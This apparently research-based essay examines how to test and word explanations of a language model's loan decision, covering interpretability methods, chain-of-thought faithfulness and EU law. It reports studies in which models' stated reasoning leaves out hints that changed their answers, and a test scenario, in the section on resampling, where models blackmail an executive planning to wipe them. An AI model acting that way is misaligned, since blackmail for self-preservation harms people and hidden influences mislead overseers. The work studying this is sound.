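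Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal interpret this as the point where the model commits to an answer, but it may only be where the model converts its answer to a letter. A model could identify the best option earlier and convert it to "B" later, and the logit lens would show nothing until then. Gurnee and colleagues found the logit lens's readings uninterpretable in earlier layers. The change was also less sharp when roman numerals replaced the letters, which suggests that the labels matter.

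For the loan, the finding mainly affects where to patch. If "approve" overtakes "refuse" at layer 25, a vector found at the last position in layer 30 could easily be a consequence of the decision rather than a reason for it. It is better to look for a reason in the activations at the contract sentence in earlier layers. The published layers are averages over many questions, so the auditor would have to find the layer for this application.

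### Several accounts of one behaviour

Even if the algorithm with S and M passes every test, another algorithm might pass too. It could have a single inner variable R, for "missed payments with nothing to offset them", and refuse whenever R = 1. It would give the same answers as the first algorithm but have no separate step for secure income.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that this problem occurs in practice. They trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. More than one circuit (a subset of the network's parts) could reproduce the behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. Several algorithms also passed the tests of causal abstraction for the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activations. Large models have far more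 candidate explanations, too many to list.

Williams and colleagues reply that there may be no single true way to divide up a network. Biologists explain the same animal through its organs, cells and molecules, and which level is most useful depends on the question. This is a good reply when the accounts are compatible. Under both the algorithm with S and the one with R, the firm would have been refused without secure income, so a letter that cites the contract is accurate either way. The reply doesn't help if the model responds to secure income on one account and to any signed contract on another. Those accounts imply different decisions when the contract is with a bankrupt customer, so the auditor should run that case.

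Circuits may also describe a decision less well than they appear to. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components, such as feed-forward layers, are similar across examples of a task, and that removing them does more damage than removing random components. But these circuits are also largely the same across different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task, but they vary from example to example. A circuit found by averaging over many loan applications could therefore be one the model uses for nearly every task, or it could differ from the one the model used in this firm's case.

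### Maps that fit anything

Sutter and colleagues raise a more serious problem for causal abstraction. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm that gives the same answers, as long as the alignment map can be arbitrarily complicated.

The main assumption is that different inputs produce different activations, so each activation identifies its input, as a serial number would. A sufficiently flexible map can then transform the activations so that one coordinate is 1 for every firm that the auditor considers to have secure income, and so that copying this coordinate has the predicted effect. In that case, the auditor attributes to the model a computation that the map performs.

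Their experiments confirm this. In one task, a model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They used flexible maps to match an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent. An auditor could use the same method to appear to show that an untrained network approves loans because of secure income.

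The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem, but object that it assumes models store information linearly, which may be false. Researchers have found that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols represent those symbols in a clearly non-linear way. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) links this issue to the question of which changes to a system should count as evidence about it, and adds that nobody has yet found a non-linear variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model. So the restriction is reasonable for now, but a failed search with linear maps doesn't show that the model lacks the representation.

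Sutter and colleagues also found that the maps needed to reach perfect accuracy became simpler as training progressed. The auditor can therefore check a result by repeating the whole procedure, with maps of the same kind, on a copy of the loan model with random weights. If the random copy scores about as well, the auditor has learned nothing from the result about why the trained model approved the loan.

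### From a labelled vector to a reason

Even when a vector has the right effects, its label comes from researchers. Lindsey and colleagues labelled features by reading texts in which the features were active, and the Jacobian lens labels a vector with a word. Williams and colleagues point out that people use "feature" both for the internal state (which philosophers call the vehicle) and for what it represents (the content). The vector is the vehicle, and whether its content is dependable income, the word "secure" or a favourable tone depends on when the vector occurs and what the model does with it.

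"Secure" is also only a concept, whereas the premise of the contract argument is that the applicant's income is secure. The vector for "secure" may be just as strong when the prompt says that only the applicant's competitor has secure income. The auditor can test for the premise by swapping the two firms' circumstances. The state that carries the premise should change with the applicant's income and not with the competitor's.

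A model could represent that premise without treating it as a reason to lend. Ye's and Boghossian's accounts of basing seem to require that the model also represent the contract as support for approval, but looking for a further vector that does this leads back to Carroll's regress.

Testing how the model uses the premise under different aims may be more useful, such as those of an ordinary bank and the fund that treats secure income as a reason to refuse. Suppose the auditor copies the same state into a prompt for each lender, and this raises the log-odds of approval at the bank but lowers them at the fund. Then the state can't simply be pushing the model towards "approve", and the model is combining the premise with the lender's aim. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could probably accept this as implicitly taking the contract as support, if it holds across many arguments, but Boghossian would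 require more.

Gurnee and colleagues have some evidence that models use a single state in such different ways. They swapped the vectors for "France" and "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It failed mostly where the original concept had been weak in the lens. The questions were also factual, and a lender's aim is probably harder to combine with a premise than a request for a capital is to combine with a country.

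## Checking the reasons the model states

Most people who want to know why a model approved a loan will read only the text it wrote and never see its activations. If the bank has the model write a chain of thought before it answers, the text might include "the contract makes the firm's income secure, so the risk is low", and the bank may be tempted to copy that sentence into the letter.

The sentence describes the reason for the decision, and that description may be wrong. It is also in the context when the model answers, so it can have a large effect on the answer even if the description is wrong. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it describes what in fact produced the decision. A model could write a faithful description that had no effect, because it would have approved the loan for the same reason without writing anything. The auditor therefore has to test both whether the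 description is accurate and whether writing it affected the decision.

### A note from the branch manager

Suppose the bank now asks the loan model for a chain of thought, and the model still approves the firm in 73 per cent of runs (log-odds of 1.0). Someone then adds the line "The branch manager favours approval" to the prompt, and approvals rise to 86 per cent (log-odds of 1.8). The stated reasoning cites only the contract and never mentions the manager.

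The reasoning leaves out the note, which affected the decision, but the contract may have affected it too. The rise of 0.8 measures only the note's effect. To measure the contract's effect, the auditor has to remove the contract and keep the note. If the log-odds fall from 1.8 to 0.3, the contract adds 1.5, just as it did without the note. In that case, the model approved the loan partly because of the contract, and its reasoning is true but incomplete. If the log-odds stay at 1.8, the note was enough without the contract, and a letter that cited only the contract would mislead the firm about how much its approval depended on keeping the contract.

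The note also doesn't account for most of the approvals. In 1,000 runs, the model approves about 730 times without the note and 858 times with it. If the note never turns an approval into a refusal, about 128 of the 858 approvals, or 15 per cent, would have been refusals without it. A reader can't tell from the text of a single run whether it was one of those 128.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible if "faithful" means that the stated reasons affected the answer, but false if it means that nothing important is missing. An applicant who asks whether the contract helped needs the first kind of faithfulness, while an auditor looking for improper influence needs the second.

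### Inserting a hint

The manager's note is an example of a hint test, which usually has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the stated reasoning acknowledges the hint.

In an early test of models' stated reasons in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models followed these cues on difficult reasoning tasks and wrote explanations that didn't mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

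*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with 12 models whose weights are public. Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and the same six kinds of hint, though he worded some of them more explicitly. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, not counting those where the hint was only the order of the options. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the reasoning openly relied on the hint. The share of cases in which it did ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

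How often models acknowledged a hint depended almost as much on the kind of hint as on the model. They acknowledged it 79.4 per cent of the time when it claimed that someone had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, 53.9 per cent when it gave a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5 per cent when it claimed that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. The professor's opinion is the closest of these to the manager's note. If these results carry over to loans, an auditor should expect models to acknowledge a senior person's opinion less often than a stolen answer.

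The rates also depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's second method first searched the reasoning for phrases such as a professor "said" or "believes", and sent only the cases without a match to a panel of three judging models. By this method, the models acknowledged the professor in 97.3 per cent of cases instead of 53.9. Most of the gap probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor and then argues for the same answer on other grounds. The loan model could write, "The manager favours approval, but I will go by the firm's finances." A search for phrases would count this as an acknowledgement, but if the note still added 0.8 to the log-odds, the sentence would be more misleading than not mentioning the manager.

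DeepSeek-R1's rate in Young's experiment was 74.8 per cent, almost double the 39 per cent that Chen's group had reported. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. A rate from a hint test therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and a bank can't use it to estimate how likely a single chain of thought is to be complete.

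Which text the bank keeps also matters, because a bank that stores only the final answers loses most of the evidence about hints. Many models produce a long chain of thought and then a short answer for the user. Using a rougher keyword search, Young found some mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned it in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. But a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so showing suppression would require comparing how often final answers leave out hints with how often they leave out other, equally important considerations.

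### Changing the reasoning

Researchers test whether the text helps to produce the answer by changing the text and letting the model answer again. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models this way on four kinds of question with two possible answers, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Replacing the whole chain of thought with three dots changed no more than 20 per cent of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the text.

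The models followed their written reasoning even when it was wrong. On questions about anachronisms, where reasoning had hardly improved accuracy, Cox and colleagues altered the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer. Each model then changed more than half of its answers. A test that only deletes the reasoning would have missed this, and an auditor might have concluded that the reasoning had no effect on the answers.

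Deleting text can also make the reasoning seem to matter more than it does. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. Without a chain of thought, the model chose to speak at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With one, this fell to 23.2 per cent. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Much of the effect came from disrupting the format, which pushed the model back towards speaking nearly every time. Mendi and Bent isolated the effect of the content by comparing the cut reasoning with the filler, and found it modest but statistically reliable.

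Deleting a single sentence is harder still, because the model may write it again. If the auditor removes "the contract makes the income secure" and lets the model continue, the contract is still in the prompt, and the same point may reappear two sentences later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling, which means generating many new continuations from a chosen point. They were extending the resampling work in *Thought Anchors*, a 2025 paper by several of the same researchers. To remove a sentence's content, they resample wherever it reappears and count how many attempts it takes before the content stays away. They then compare the outcomes with and without it:

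importance = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i when the sentence's content is absent, and qᵢ is its probability when the sentence is present. If removing a sentence lowered the probability of approving the loan from 0.73 to 0.70, its importance would be about 0.002.

They applied this to a scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and finds emails revealing that he is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning includes sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences disappeared after one to four attempts in all four models. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of sentences that set out a plan.

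This is good evidence that writing about survival did little to produce the blackmail. It is weaker evidence that self-preservation had no influence, because the emails about the planned wipe were still in the prompt and could have affected the model even if it wrote nothing about survival. Macar and colleagues accept that their method can't detect everything that happens inside the model. In the loan example, removing every sentence about the contract from the reasoning might leave the log-odds at 1.0. That would show that the sentences weren't needed, but the auditor would have to remove the contract from the prompt as well to find out whether it affected the decision.

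Resampled text also has more effect than text from elsewhere. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the rate of blackmail hardly changed. Sentences with the same meaning that the model generated itself at that point had much larger effects, sometimes stopping the blackmail entirely. The handwritten sentences often fitted badly with the surrounding text, and the models ignored or soon overrode them. So if an auditor writes a sceptical sentence about the contract into the reasoning and nothing changes, that doesn't show that the reasoning has no influence.

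### Moving the reasoning to another prompt

The manager's note could affect the answer directly, or it could do so by changing what the model writes before answering. Macar and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by copying reasoning from one prompt into another. They gave a 14-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and found 40 questions on which the hint raised the probability of the wrong answer it favoured by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied its first sentence, then its first two, and so on, into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish 100 times from each point.

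The more of the text Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. They call this "nudged reasoning". The hint seems to influence many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. For example, the word "Wait", which often introduces a reconsideration, appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had a hint.

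The gradual rise is less informative than it looks, because the researchers selected texts that ended in the hinted answer. Copying more of a chain of thought that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also make the model more likely to give that answer. Comparing the effects of the two kinds of text would show how much of the bias came from the hint. The result does establish that reasoning can carry an influence to the answer without reporting it.

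An auditor could use a simpler version for the loan. The table gives invented log-odds for complete chains of thought. These were written with or without the manager's note and then placed after each prompt.

| Prompt in which the model answers | Reasoning written without the note | Reasoning written with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| With the note | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Changing only the reasoning adds 0.6, and changing only the prompt adds 0.2, so about three quarters of the note's effect passes through reasoning that never mentions the note. The auditor can then compare the texts the model wrote with the note to those it wrote without it. Perhaps the model calls the missed payments "isolated" in 60 per cent of the first set and 30 per cent of the second. The auditor couldn't see this from any single text, because "isolated" is a reasonable description of two missed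 payments.

Macar and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job. The résumés differed only in the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Chains of thought in such tasks almost never mention race or sex. The researchers grouped similar sentences from the chains of thought and measured how much each group of sentences changed the probability of an interview. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that lowered it most. Sentences that raised it were somewhat more common for names suggesting a Black woman than for names suggesting a White man, though the correlation was weak (0.25).

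A regression suggested that differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the names' effect across eight résumés. That figure is uncertain, because the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight and because the regression, unlike the resampling, relies on correlations. If it is roughly right, "overqualified" can be a reason the model really used against a candidate, even though it would have given that reason less often under another name. Similarly, the model could really have used the contract as a reason, even if it would have mentioned the contract less often if the manager's note had been different.

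### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Some researchers suspect that a chain of thought often comes too late to affect the answer. Cox and colleagues trained probes on activations at the last token before the reasoning begins to predict the model's final answer. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, where guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was above 0.9 for most combinations of model and task, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction problems, where reasoning also improved the models' accuracy most. Google's Gemma 2 9B, for instance, got 65 per cent of the deductions right without a chain of thought and 90 per cent with one.

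Steering the models along the probe's direction while they wrote often reversed the answer, and the text changed to fit the new one. In one case, a model had been about to correctly judge a sentence about Lionel Messi. When steered, it wrote that he was a basketball player and drew the wrong conclusion from that. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

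Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found much the same in two models trained to reason at length and asked to decide whether to call a software tool. Probes predicted the choice before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9 on both test sets. Steering reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of the choices, depending on the model and the test set. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool set the volume, one model normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

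These examples show that a model can write supporting reasons for an answer that researchers have forced on it, but not that it does so when nobody interferes. In both experiments the steering continued throughout the reasoning, and in Cox's it also continued while the model wrote its answer. The steering may therefore have influenced the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. When Cox and colleagues tried their method on one model trained to reason at length, the probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

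In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) obtained their main result without probes. They cut the chain of thought after each sentence, told the model to answer immediately, and recorded how its answer changed. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed on only 32 per cent of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

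The average hides large differences between tasks. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in about 2 per cent of tool-choice cases, 41 per cent of multiple-choice questions, and 81 per cent of mathematical problems. Counting changed answers also misses changes in confidence. Suppose the loan model's log-odds of approval are 0.2 when it has to answer at once and 2.0 after it reasons about the contract. The reasoning raises the probability of approval from 0.55 to 0.88, but this method would record no change because "approve" was already the more probable answer.

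A forced answer may also come from a different process than the one the model uses when it can reason first. In the conversation task, Qwen3-8B nearly always chose to speak when it couldn't reason first. An answer forced at the start of its reasoning would have reflected this tendency rather than an early version of its eventual decision.

Mendi and Bent found that the decision in their task formed during the reasoning. Probes at the end of the prompt predicted it with an AUC of only 0.66, compared with 0.63 for a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. This comparison matters because a probe can predict an answer that is obvious from the question even if the model hasn't settled on it. At the end of the reasoning, the probes' AUC was 0.98. When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to answer directly, a probe predicted its decision almost perfectly (0.997) from the prompt.

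These experiments suggest that the answer tends to be available early when the model could have answered well without reasoning, and later when it needs to work something out. A loan application could be either kind of problem, and the bank can get a first indication of which by comparing the model's immediate decisions with those it makes after a chain of thought.

### What an answer probe may be reading

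A probe can also pick up a word the model is about to write rather than the model's decision. If the loan model is about to write "some lenders would refuse", the activation just before "refuse" has to help produce that word, so a probe could read "refuse" from it even if the model goes on to approve the loan. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) set out to measure this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*.

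Han and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and examined its activation at the token just before it first named a candidate it would later reject. A probe trained to identify the candidate about to appear was right 97 per cent of the time, while one trained to identify the final answer was right 22 per cent of the time, close to the 19 per cent expected by chance. In an exploratory test, they replaced this activation with one from just before a different candidate. The model then named that candidate 70 per cent of the time, but its final answer almost never changed.

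This pattern didn't hold when Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Probes could read the final answer much better than the option the model was about to mention, even before it had mentioned any option. The two experiments differed in model, task, probe and the positions tested, and Han and colleagues couldn't determine which difference mattered.

The problem is less serious for Cox's probes and the earliest ones in the tool experiment, because they read activations before the reasoning, when the model is usually not about to name an answer. The probes at the end of the reasoning in *Why2Speak* are more affected, because the model writes its decision next. The AUC of the *Why2Speak* probes also stayed close to that of the words-only classifier for most of the reasoning and rose sharply near the end. The decision may have formed that late, or it may have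 formed earlier in a way that the probe couldn't read until the model was about to write it.

### Whether an early answer shows rationalisation

Suppose a probe does find "approve" before the loan model has written any reasoning, and the reasoning then cites the contract. The contract could still be a real reason for the decision, though many people would call this rationalisation, because the model has processed the whole prompt, including both arguments, before it starts to reason in writing. In the earlier tests it answered at once, and removing the contract still lowered the log-odds by 1.5. A model can therefore use an argument without writing about it, and later text can describe that use correctly. Similarly, a loan officer who sees within seconds that a contract makes a firm safe can spend an hour on the memo and still give the reason she actually used.

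Cox and colleagues define post-hoc reasoning by its timing, as reasoning that comes after the answer is settled. The kind of rationalisation that should worry a bank also requires that the stated reasons differ from whatever settled the answer. Some of the early-answer results suggest that the reasons are present early too. When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into words, they mostly got general concepts such as "impossible" instead of labels for the answers, and the fact that a sentence describes something impossible is a good reason to call it an anachronism. In *Why2Speak*, the activations carried information about what the conversation lacked, such as a correction or a definition, before the decision was readable.

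The auditor can tell the two cases apart by removing the contract from the prompt and measuring the early answer. Suppose that, with the manager's note present, the log-odds before any reasoning are 1.8 with the contract and 0.3 without it. Then the early answer already depends on the contract, so reasoning that cites the contract is correct about that, though it still omits the note. If the early log-odds are 1.8 with or without the contract, and removing it doesn't change the final decision either, the model has cited a reason that made no difference to this decision.

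An early answer is still a problem if the reasoning is meant to serve as a check. If nothing the model could plausibly write would have changed "approve" to "refuse", its paragraph on the missed payments doesn't show that it reconsidered them. Cox and colleagues point out that a model that is confident at the start may be right to discount contrary reasoning, since its first answer is often right, but this becomes a fault when the first answer is wrong. The bank could test whether the reasoning can affect the decision by resampling it until it contains a serious doubt about the missed payments and counting how often the decision changes.

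### How people explain their choices

People also give reasons that can't have caused their choices. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether position had affected them, nearly all said no. Psychologists call such sincere but false explanations confabulation.

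Nisbett and Wilson thought that people often infer the reasons for their choices from general ideas about why anyone chooses something. As evidence, they noted that outsiders who only heard a description of the situation tended to give the same explanations as the people in it. On this view, people explain their choices correctly when the plausible cause happens to be the real one, but miss causes nobody would think of, such as an item's position on a table.

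The same may be true of the loan model. Almost any model that read the application would guess that a supply contract counts in favour of approval, so the loan model's statement that the contract did so is weak evidence about how it decided. The auditor can ask a second model, which took no part in the decision, to guess what influenced it. If the guesses match the measured effects as well as the loan model's own statements do, those statements are no evidence that the loan model has special knowledge of how it decided. Plunkett and colleagues used random preferences in their experiments to guard against such guessing.

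The comparison with the shoppers fits best when the model explains itself after answering, because the shoppers chose first and gave reasons later. A chain of thought, by contrast, comes before the answer. Models are also easier to investigate than shoppers, because an auditor can run the same decision a thousand times with and without the manager's note. Suppose someone asks the loan model afterwards whether the note influenced it, and it writes that only the contract mattered. The auditor should rely on the rise of 0.8 instead of that answer, just as Nisbett and Wilson relied on which stockings people chose.

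## Wording the explanation

A bank that has run all these tests still has to write a letter explaining its decision. The tests produce probabilities and differences in log-odds, but the letter will use phrases like "considered" and "based on", which may imply more than the bank has tested.

### Seven wordings and the evidence for them

The table lists seven things the bank might write about the contract. The last column uses the invented results for the prompt in which the model answers at once.

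| Wording | Evidence it needs | The loan example |
|---|---|---|
| The argument was in the context | A stored copy of everything the model could read, including its own earlier output | The prompt contains the sentence |
| It raised the probability of approval | Many runs of the same prompt with and without the argument | 0.38 without it, 0.73 with it |
| Its content did | Replacements that keep the length and tone, and paraphrases that keep the facts | 0.40 with the copier contract, 0.69 to 0.77 with paraphrases |
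| It counted for more than the objection | The effect of each argument, measured with the other in place | The contract adds 1.5 to the log-odds, and the missed payments subtract 1.0 |
| The decision ran through a representation of it | Patching or removing an internal state, with checks on what the state carries | Patching carries 75 per cent of the difference between two prompts, but what the state represents is still open |
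| The model took it to support approval | The evidence for a representation, and a response that varies with the contract's strength and the lender's aim | Not established |
| The model can be held to it | Consistent use of the same reason in new cases and under challenge, and someone who answers for lapses | Not established for the model, though the bank can be held to its letter |

Wordings further down the table are harder to establish, but a later one doesn't always imply the earlier ones. For example, the decision could run through a representation of the contract even if the missed payments counted for more.

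"It raised the probability" also needs a comparison. The probability of approval was 0.73 with the contract, 0.38 with no contract argument, and 0.23 with a cancelled contract. A bank that wanted the contract to look decisive could quote the rise from 0.23 without mentioning that the comparison was with a cancelled contract, so the letter should state what the bank compared.

Most applicants would take "We considered your contract" to mean that the contract could have made a difference. If the model approves every "priority client" and ignores everything else, "considered" is misleading, even though the contract was in the prompt. "Based on your contract" suggests more, so the bank should have tested weaker contracts before writing it.

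Negative findings also need careful wording. Suppose the auditor runs the prompt 50 times with a detail and 50 times without it, and the approval rates are about the same. With rates near 73 per cent, a gap of up to about 17 percentage points could be due to chance. The bank can write that it found no effect of that size, but the test doesn't show that the detail had no effect.

Even an internal state that represents the whole premise about the firm's income doesn't show that the model treated the contract as a reason for approval. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system could treat a proposition as true, have it as a goal, or only suppose it. The auditor could test for this by replacing the contract sentence with "if it wins the supply contract it has bid for, its income will be secure." If this raised the log-odds as much as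 a signed contract does, the model would not be distinguishing a possible contract from an actual one, and the letter shouldn't describe the model as having made a judgement about the firm's income.

### What the explanation is for

The most demanding wording is not always the most useful. Chalmers distinguishes explainability, which is explanation for ordinary people such as a patient given a diagnosis, from interpretability, which is explanation for researchers and is often technical. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) discusses the philosopher Carlos Zednik's framework, which distinguishes levels of analysis. On his account, a person affected by a decision mostly needs to know what the system did and why, while a developer may need to know how and where in the system it happened.

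A broker who wants to predict whether the model will approve another firm needs to know that the contract's content matters, how much it adds, and how quickly the effect shrinks as the contract gets weaker. Knowing whether the model represents secure income is less important, although it might help with an application unlike any the auditor has tested.

An engineer repairing a fault needs different information depending on where the repair will be made. If the bank finds that a branch manager's note influences decisions and thinks it shouldn't, it can remove such notes from its prompts. To do that, it only needs to know that the note raised the probability of approval. If the model reacts to the word "secure" regardless of what the word describes, and the bank wants to correct this by steering, the engineer has to find the internal state responsible, which gives the bank a practical reason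 to pay for the more expensive tests.

An applicant contesting a decision needs a reason they can dispute. If the letter says the contract hardly helped because it had only a week left, an applicant whose contract runs for three years can point out the mistake. They can't do much with the information that activations at one word carried 75 per cent of a difference. Applicants also need to know about anything that influenced the decision and shouldn't have, even if it doesn't appear in the model's stated reasoning.

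To assign responsibility, an investigator needs to know who put each item into the context and who decided to act on the answer. The manager wrote the note, someone else designed a prompt that included it, and a third person may have decided that the model's answer would be final. The only evidence the investigator needs about the model is that the note made approval more likely. Writing that "the model decided to trust the manager" would draw attention away from the people who made these choices.

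### Zerilli's case for explaining decisions by reasons

Researchers have many methods for explaining the outputs of neural networks in terms people can follow, often without a fuller account of how the network computed them. Zerilli (2020), in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that this approach is broadly right, although critics regard the lack of a fuller account as a defect.

Zerilli starts from the observation that people normally explain their own decisions by what they believed and wanted, even when the decision is official and the stakes are high. A loan officer who turns someone down has to give reasons, but nobody asks for a scan of the officer's brain. Zerilli concludes that an explanation with the same kind of structure will often be enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. He allows that some cases require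 a deeper explanation.

He is relying on Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals. *Intentional and mechanistic explanation in the context of AI* (Halina, 2023) describes the similar view that people should aim for intentional explanations where AI replaces human decision-makers, and contrasts it with a mechanistic approach. The loan model has replaced a loan officer, so this view applies to it.

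The main objection is that explanations in terms of reasons encourage misplaced trust. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it coherent and understandable) and its utility (whether it helps them do what they want). Sun warns that unfaithful explanations may give people unjustified confidence in a model's outputs and hide how it fails.

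Whether the objection is right depends on what Zerilli means by an explanation that "tracks" behaviour. If the explanation only has to sound like something a sensible lender would think, the objection is right, because a language model can produce a sensible-sounding reason for almost any decision. If it has to predict correctly what the model would do if the contract were cancelled, weaker or missing, the bank has to test it, and many plausible explanations would fail.

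The objection still has some force after testing. An applicant who reads that the model "judged the income to be secure" will probably assume that it would also notice a bankrupt customer, because a loan officer who could make the first judgement would usually make the second. The auditor may never have tested that case. Choosing words that suggest less therefore helps. Chalmers notes that "models", "goals" and "probabilities" have fewer human connotations than "beliefs", "desires" and "credences". The bank could write that the contract "made approval more likely", which still gives the applicant a reason without suggesting that the model has a loan officer's general competence.

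Technical explanations that don't mention reasons can also mislead people, as a dispute over a mobile phone contract shows.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent her a score suggesting that her credit was very good. The Austrian court handling the case found clear indications that this information was false, since the actual assessment had treated her as not creditworthy.

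The dispute led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court held that this is a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which they can't do fully without understanding the reasons that led to it.

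The Court of Justice held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a year's worth of other scores so that she could check the result. The loan model's formula would include billions of weights, but a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining its decision.

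The judgment doesn't directly address whether a list of reasons would be enough. A list could be suitable in form, because the judgment cites guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria it relied on. But the reasons must be those "actually applied", and people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must be able to understand how the company used the data. By this standard, a list copied from a model's chain of thought would not be enough without evidence that the listed reasons affected the decision.

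The Court of Justice also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result. The bank can produce this by editing the application and running the model again, without examining the model's activations. In terms of the table, the bank would need evidence about the effect of the contract's content, but not about whether the model represents the contract as support. It would still have to describe the procedure, including that it asked a language model and followed its answer.

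If a company believes that the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The right belongs to people, not companies, so the firm in the loan example would have it only if it were a sole trader. It is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court has interpreted this broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier judgment, a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

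### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide that predates the 2026 amendments, notes that the organisation using the system must give the explanation, even if a human takes part in the decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* mentions that these uses include assessing the creditworthiness of individuals.

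The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, left the text of Article 86 unchanged and kept the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments move dates only for obligations they specifically address. This suggests that Article 86 already applies.

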